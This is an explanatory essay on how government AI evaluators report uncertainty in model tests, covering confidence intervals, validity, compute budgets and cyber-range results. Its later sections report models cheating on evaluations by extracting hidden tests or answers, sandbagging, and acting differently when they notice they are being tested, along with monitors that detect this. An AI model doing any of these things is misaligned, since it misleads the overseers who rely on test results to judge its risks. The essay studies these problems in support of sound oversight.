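# How government AI evaluators should report uncertainty about their own methods

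## What government AI evaluators report and how their tests can mislead

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests artificial intelligence models and reports the results to officials. Each evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision. An official may want to know, for example, whether a new model can find holes in banking software or talk a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Britain and the United States founded the first of these bodies in 2023. By mid-2026, 11 jurisdictions had something similar, including the European Union, India and Singapore, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Nobody has settled how well the tests measure real danger, so officials also need to know how reliable the method behind a result is, which is harder to fit into a briefing than a score.

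### Who the evaluators are and what they can do

Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. No British statute requires companies to hand over their models, so AISI tests by agreement. Ministers receive its findings as advice, and no licence or ban depends on them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public survey of its two years of testing, covers more than 30 systems. Developers gave AISI access through their own interfaces, in some cases before release and with different safeguards from those on the public version. The report does not name any model or company. AISI also withholds its method for the riskiest tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

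The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its name now includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses the models of rival countries and their adoption abroad. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing.

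Under an executive order from June 2026, national security agencies are to build a classified benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to these "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch an error in the standard or in the decisions about which models meet it. The White House finalised the voluntary framework for these tests in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for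 testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

CAISI takes part in this pre-release testing, but its own position is insecure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three of its senior officials. An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics quoted in the investigation worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others expect the move to bring prominence and perhaps money. Whom CAISI reports to directly affects how much doubt reaches the reader, because caveats are easier to cut from a briefing than scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),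 a draft opened for public comment in November, still offers guidance on method. It covers how to measure "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with a model's help.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office's measurements can lead to a penalty that the company will contest, so it has legal as well as scientific reasons to know how far its tests can be trusted.

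### Sampling error

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts to reach a protected file on a small simulated office network, and the model succeeds three times. Ten is a realistic number, since AISI ran each task ten times per model unless it noted otherwise. The evaluator could report a success rate of 30%, but another ten attempts might well have produced two successes or five, because a model's output varies from run to run. This is sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of tasks or attempts.

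Evaluators usually show it as a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole test, would capture the true rate about 95 times in 100. A good method for small counts is Edwin Wilson's, from 1927. It keeps every candidate rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, the standard error being the typical distance between an observed share and the true one:

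|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range shrinks to about 22% to 40%. With no successes in ten attempts, it runs from zero to about 28%. The choice of method matters in this last case because the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the task impossible.

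The range from 11% to 60% already looks uncomfortably wide for a ministerial briefing, and it accounts only for chance variation across ten attempts. The same results would give the same range even if the simulated network were nothing like a real one, the evaluator had given the model poor tools, or the model had recognised the exercise and held back. A thousand attempts would narrow the range, but the estimate could still be badly wrong as a measure of danger.

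### One set of questions and the class it stands for

Most evaluations use many tasks, so the interval around a score could describe more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two that evaluators often conflate, benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of similar questions.

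Suppose a model answers 20 questions ten times each, getting 12 right every time and 8 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with practically no uncertainty, because a rerun would give the same score. But the 20 questions are a small sample from a larger pool, and a different 20 could easily have included 9 or 15 that the model can answer. Treating the result as 12 successes in 20 draws gives a Wilson interval of about 39% to 78% for accuracy on the whole pool.

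The general rule has two parts. Let *n* be the number of questions, *k* the number of attempts at each, *W* the variance between attempts at the same question, and *B* the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right. Then

variance of the score as an estimate of benchmark accuracy = *W* / (*nk*)

variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*)

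Repeating the same questions shrinks only the term with *W*, and the evaluator has to write more questions to shrink the term with *B*. An interval built for benchmark accuracy omits *B*, so it is too narrow for any statement about the wider class. Officials nearly always want a statement about that class rather than about 20 particular questions.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, illustrates this with 22 leading models on three well-known benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The results would then support the claim that one model outperforms the other on those questions, but not on the subject as a whole. The summary also compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%, though the average scores don't show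 how the models' results varied. On word problems about small tables, the models were consistent across repeat attempts at the same question, but their accuracy varied between questions. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent across repeat attempts, but their accuracy varied less between questions. By the rule above, an evaluator should spend extra effort on new questions for the table problems and on repeat attempts for the logic task.

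Keller and colleagues prefer the generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gives narrower intervals than plain averaging but requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) computes a success rate for each task and then takes the standard error across tasks. This is sound, because the error bars then account for the choice of tasks. But the bars show standard errors, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. A reader who mistakes them for 95% intervals will think the results are about twice as precise as they are.

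All of this assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the class. Often, though, someone wrote whatever questions came to mind or reused an old exam, without sampling from the class at all.

### Whether the test measures the ability in its title

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. If the protected file in the invented test had a factory-default password, three successes would show that the model knows common passwords, but not that it is skilled at intrusion.

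In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and tests of different things should agree less. But BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Developers often report it as their only bias test, so a good score in a release document may mostly reflect the model's reasoning ability. Among safety benchmarks generally, tests that shared a label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement may mean that one of the tests is bad, or that two teams had different and equally defensible ideas of what "bias" is. In either case, an official can't tell from the label alone what the evaluator measured.

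Difficulty labels have the same weakness. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they require, from novice to expert, so "expert-level" mainly describes the person who would otherwise do the work. In the GPQA-Diamond data, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the actual difficulty for models. Those were science questions, and difficulty labels may be more accurate for cyber tasks.

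*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of how common such problems are. It started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about what each article's authors set out to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored them and what they claimed.

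Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests of any kind, and 53.4% came with evidence for construct validity. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better counted as such evidence. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Random sampling from a defined pool of questions makes generalized accuracy straightforward to estimate, but only 17.1% of benchmarks chose any of their questions this way.

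The reviewers recorded only what each article reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its article doesn't defend its validity. In a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers each coded, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the figures are less precise than they look. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and the private test suites of government evaluators. It describes the research literature that those evaluators draw on, so its figures are not error rates for AISI or CAISI. AISI already does better than five-sixths of the field in one respect, because it reports error bars.

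Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but much less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning", a phrase its makers also used. Validity depends on the claim being made, so the same score can support a narrow claim in a report without supporting a broader one.

### From the test to the world

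A test can measure the right ability and still mislead, because test conditions differ from real ones. External validity is whether a test result also holds in the real world. The simulated office network has no security staff watching it, so the test overstates how well the model would do against a defended network. The test could also understate what a real intruder could achieve with the model, because the intruder could step in whenever the model got stuck.

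In an AISI biology study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. This is strong evidence that the models help novices write protocols. AISI scores protocols against a rubric and has had selected ones tried in a laboratory, which gives some evidence of whether they work in practice. The interval does not reflect uncertainty about whether the novices could have carried out their protocols, obtained the materials and gone unnoticed.

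The UK AI Security Institute warns in an appendix that results from controlled tasks may not carry over to settings with cost, delay and integration problems. These problems would all make a model less effective in practice than in the test. A model can also be more effective in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that real conditions may allow approaches the evaluators never tried. An official who hears only that "real-world performance may differ" can't tell whether to expect the model to do better or worse than it did in the test.

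### Why a failure proves less than a success

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing budget. When elicitation is weak, the score understates the model's ability, sometimes by a lot. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, describe a case from 2024. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors. Another team, Project Naptime, then put the same model in a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A confidence interval around the original 5% would have fallen far short of 71%.

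Success in any capability test is therefore more conclusive than failure. If the model reaches the protected file even once, it is able to do so, at least under those conditions. The result is a lower bound, meaning the model's true ability may be greater but should not be less. If it never reaches the file, it may lack the ability, the evaluator may not have found the right tools, or the model may have been unlucky. A model with a true success rate of one in 20 would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, but an attacker could try a thousand times.

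The lower bound holds only if the success was genuine. If the answers were in the model's training data, or the model found a way to cheat the scoring, a success shows very little.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. That seems logically right but somewhat too strong as advice. They acknowledge that for misuse by people, the relevant limit is what attackers can get out of a model, and that evaluators with better access than the attackers could in principle reach it. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a hostile state. How much a model's failure shows therefore depends on how hard the evaluators tried, relative to the effort expected from the attackers of concern, and readers can conclude little from the failure without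 knowing the evaluators' effort.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it may be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities because it often has no access to fine-tuning (further training that can adapt a model to a task), does not use the maximum computing budget, and does not always build special scaffolds. In its own comparison on a public software-engineering benchmark, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap had narrowed by the later tests, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy.

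More effort from the evaluator cannot fully solve the problem if the model behaves differently when tested. It might act more cautiously than it would in use, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests to look for this. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about intending to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. AISI acknowledges that models could still be sandbagging in ways its monitors cannot detect.

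## The UK AI Security Institute's reports on cyber-attack tests

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same result as in the invented office network example. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and released it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI published the result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a short post for general readers. AISI tested the model on the same simulated network again within weeks, so readers can see how long a finding of this kind lasts.

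### Three completions in ten attempts

AISI ran two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

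AISI concluded from this that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone has given it access to the network. This is the right way to state a lower bound, provided the successes were genuine. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI also explained that the range was easier than a real target because it had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

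That sentence appears under the heading "Implications", after all the results and charts. The opening summary gives milder caveats: the tests were "controlled evaluations" on "vulnerable networks", and the testers had directed the model and given it network access. Someone who reads only the summary learns that the networks were weak, but not that nobody was defending them.

AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial control equipment. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. Without that explanation, many readers would have concluded that the model lacked that skill.

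AISI reported less about statistical uncertainty. It gave no confidence interval for the three completions in ten, which would again run from about 11% to 60%. Its chart of steps completed shades the area between the worst run and the best, which readers could easily mistake for a confidence interval. Extra runs can widen this range but never narrow it, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval. In July, by contrast, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model, had error bars labelled as 95% confidence intervals. Even a correct interval would describe only the one network tested, not company networks in general.

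### What the retellings kept

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* listed the defenders and tools missing from the test and quoted the "cannot say for sure" sentence in full. But its second paragraph said AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested the model on a hardened network, so it did not know whether the model could do this.

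Airbus Protect (2026), a consultancy in the Airbus group, made the opposite error and overstated the test's realism. On its company blog, it described the evaluation as the first to test Mythos rigorously against "real-world cyber capabilities", although AISI had written a paragraph on how the range differed from the real world.

Other coverage included the limit. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* listed the lack of active defences in its key points at the top. These few examples don't show how often coverage included the limit. But both distortions appear in summarising sentences, where writers have to compress. AISI had not supplied a one-sentence summary that included the limit, so each writer wrote their own.

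### The same model a month later

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a developer can produce several under one name. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

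The counts are too small to show that the rise from three completions to six reflects a doubling of ability. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result adds some evidence of a real improvement, as does Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the stronger checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The index includes AISI's own tests, so it is not a fully independent check.

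Epoch AI also established that the stronger checkpoint is the version Anthropic gave its selected partners on 7 April. AISI's April post therefore described a weaker model than the one those partners were already using, and it did not mention checkpoints. Some commentators argued that spring that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to people comparing different versions. In May, AISI itself warned that large jumps in capability do not always need a new model release. An evaluator can easily avoid this confusion by giving the exact version and the dates of testing next to the score.

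### How far the score depends on the computing budget

AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the number a model may read and write is a common measure of its computing budget. Performance was still rising at the limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to raise it further. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, had also suggested that larger budgets improve performance.

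A larger study followed in the summer, which AISI summarised in *More compute, more capability*. The researchers let each attempt run far beyond the usual cut-off and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of six models on five public benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five they told it only that the answer had been saved. They added existing AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and from five models on The Last Ones.

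The result for each model is a curve instead of a score. Let *S*(*t*) be the percentage of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens. To see whether the curve is still climbing at the cap *C*, the researchers calculated

*g* = [*S*(*C*) − *S*(*C*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling of the budget. They treated anything under 1 as a plateau. Suppose a model has solved 60% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million. Then *g* is about 10, and the final 63% is only a lower bound. On the capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks yielded only at budgets of 10 million or more, and no model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million.

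How much the scores rose depends on where the comparison starts. AISI's post starts at 1 million tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, and a similar increase improved it by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. McFadyen and colleagues start instead from the budgets that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
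|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

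The 25% gain for software in the public post shrinks to 0.3 and 1.3 points, because many evaluators already allow far more than 1 million tokens. The two comparisons are compatible, but an official who read only the post would think that ordinary software evaluations miss much more than they do. The two large gains in the table have margins almost as wide as the gains, probably because some models benefited far more than others. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the average gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not.

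None of this weakens the case for cyber tests, where the curves rose steeply and an intruder can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. AISI also estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the complete attacks that worry officials most. If a model fails under a cap, the reader can't tell whether it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

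METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that a raw score is fine if, given a reasonable budget, extra spending makes little difference, but that a measure has to account for spending if extra spending improves results a lot. By that rule, a HealthBench score can be reported without a curve showing how it changes with spending, but a score on The Last Ones means little unless the budget is reported too.

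### Estimates of how fast the ability doubles

Ministers also want to know how fast the danger is growing. AISI measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's May post estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. This is unusually good reporting because the same sentence gives the result, the token budget, the reliability and the kind of task it applies to.

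In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. AISI described the change as an acceleration and dated the faster trend from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. It did not separate the effect of newer models from the effect of choosing that starting date.

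Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above both trend lines. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and it gave a good reason. Its test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, few of them timed with human experts, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model solves every task, the test can show that its time horizon is long but can't measure its length.

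AISI ran a sensitivity analysis, a recalculation under other defensible choices, to check how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn moved the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The computing budget mattered far more than the choice of models. In the summer study, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A slope that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, or growth of roughly 17 times in a year. AISI did not publish that figure, and it is only a rough indication because the two trends cover different sets of models.

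The larger budget also raised the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the set AISI described in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate must rest partly on extrapolation. AISI also said in May that horizons became impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million cap. The later study used a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps an estimate finite when a model solves nearly every task. The 14-hour estimate therefore deserves less trust than the 2-hour one, but AISI printed them side by side with only the word "roughly" to qualify them.

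AISI had called its curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) nonetheless referred to a growth law in its title. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported AISI's doubt about whether there was a new trend, but described "cyber capabilities" as doubling, although AISI had measured the length of tasks. It mentioned active defences only as something AISI was adding to future tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* ended with AISI's statement of what the evidence does not settle, including how models would perform against defended systems.

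### A harder network in December

In April, AISI said it would build hardened ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from Zero Energy, the hardest so far. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it. All 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, as did all 11 attempts by GPT-6 Astra that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

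Sampling error is a minor concern here, since the Wilson interval for a result of 12 out of 12 is about 76% to 100%. The test conditions matter more. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, all of which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports in its first paragraph. AISI mentioned the safeguards in its introduction, much higher up than the main caveat in April. Kovacs's headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), includes none of these conditions, but few headlines have room for them.

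The result answers part of the question that AISI left open in April. A well-defended company has both a securely configured network and people who respond to intruders. Zero Energy suggests that a securely configured network is no longer enough to stop the best models, but it did not test them against people who respond to intruders. Because the models were OpenAI's, it also does not establish what Mythos Preview could have done.

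### The missing probability

In these reports, AISI stated that the test range lacked defenders instead of writing that "real-world performance may differ", so a reader can tell that the range was easier than a guarded network. AISI also dated its estimates and published revised estimates alongside the old ones. Few developers or academic groups explain as clearly why a failed test might mean little.

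But neither the April post nor the May post gives a probability or a graded level of confidence for the claim that matters most to officials. "Cannot say for sure" is true whether the chance that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended bank is 5% or 80%, but a minister would act differently in the two cases. AISI's staff had watched the model work through the range and knew which defences were missing, so they were better placed than almost anyone to say which figure was closer.

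AISI has a reasonable defence, since it had no record of past attacks from which to calculate such a number, and a figure based on judgement could look like a measurement. Advising the public is also the job of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, which does grade its claims by likelihood. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. But that judgement is about the threat in general, and cannot replace one about whether a particular model could defeat a particular level of defence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, came closer. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Even this conclusion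 has no probability attached, but it tells readers where Irregular thinks the limit of the model's abilities lies.

AISI's staff clearly hold such beliefs. When the Zero Energy results came out, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If AISI had published that expectation in advance, for instance as a 10% chance that any model would solve the range by the end of the year, officials could have checked the forecast against the result and judged how much to trust AISI's next forecast.

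## Test results distorted by models that cheat or recognise the test

In June 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete. The highest of its three estimates was more than 20 times the lowest. Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools, so the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

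### One model and three time horizons

METR's time horizon, like AISI's, is a length of task in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times to get the length of each task. The model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

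odds of success on a task of length *t* = (*h* / *t*)ᵝ

When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the fall is often gradual. According to the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. An official who hears only "12 hours" could easily think the model reliably completes tasks of that length.

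METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes extracted hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but this time it also published the results of two other rules:

| Rule for runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
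| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 33% and assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly in those runs. Discarding them gives 50% and assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the honest runs. Counting them as successes gives 67% and assumes that it would have solved the task without cheating. Nobody knows which assumption is closest to the truth, because a model may cheat when it is stuck or just because a shortcut is available.

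A gap between 33% and 67% on a few tasks became a gap between 11 and 270 hours because METR has so few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes over 30. As with AISI's cyber tasks, if a model passes nearly all of them, its horizon lies somewhere beyond the longest task, where there is no data to estimate it. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is how the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

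To build an interval, METR recomputes the horizon many times from random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks are in the set, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its usual results. But it cannot reflect the choice of rule for cheating, because every resample uses the same rule. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the higher estimates, and the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours excludes the lowest one. A range covering all three would run from five hours to several years, which is too wide to be useful. It is better to report the three estimates separately, with the assumption behind each.

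A single scoring decision multiplied the estimate for Sol by about 24, a much larger change than those METR found in its earlier sensitivity analysis. In March, METR tried other defensible ways of fitting the curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out tasks that were already public lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. These changes were large, but METR found that reasonable choices generally kept the result inside the original interval.

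METR wrote that it did "not consider any of these numbers" a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The trade site eWeek (2026) reported all three figures and included that caveat. The Decoder also included it, but under a subheading with the words "Mythos still leads". Claude Mythos Preview had scored "at least 16 hours" in an earlier test, so it leads only if METR's usual rule is right for Sol.

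### What METR concluded without a usable number

METR instead assessed Sol's danger using benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on this evidence, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it reached "Critical", the highest level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework.

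This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is less independent than it looks. The scores came from the developer, and METR's summary does not list them. The trend may be based partly on time-horizon measurements, the same method that had just failed. When METR assessed an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on the "relatively predictable observed trend" in its own time-horizon results. A trend also can't rule out a jump, and weeks earlier AISI had reported two models well above its own trend lines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed Sol below even the "High" level for self-improvement, but this adds little support, since METR was already using OpenAI's numbers.

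Results published after the release fit METR's conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that Sol led its coding index and came first in all three of the underlying tests, tying with a rival in one. In OpenAI's own figures, Sol was 13.1 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional tasks, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it scored 64.6% to Fable 5's 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark. A model that could do 270-hour software tasks would probably not have trailed a rival by 15 points at repairing software. However, most benchmarks consist of much shorter tasks, so these results can't precisely establish Sol's time horizon.

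METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusion or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

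The warning applies most to the inference about danger, because METR drew it partly from scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR could have published findings based on public information even if OpenAI objected. A government evaluator that tests by agreement with developers may be in a similar position, and officials need to know who could have blocked a finding from being published, even if nobody tried to.

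### How much cheating a monitor misses

AISI looked for the same problem in its own capture-the-flag tasks in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label does not imply that the model intended to deceive. A language model monitor read the record of each run and marked any cheating it found.

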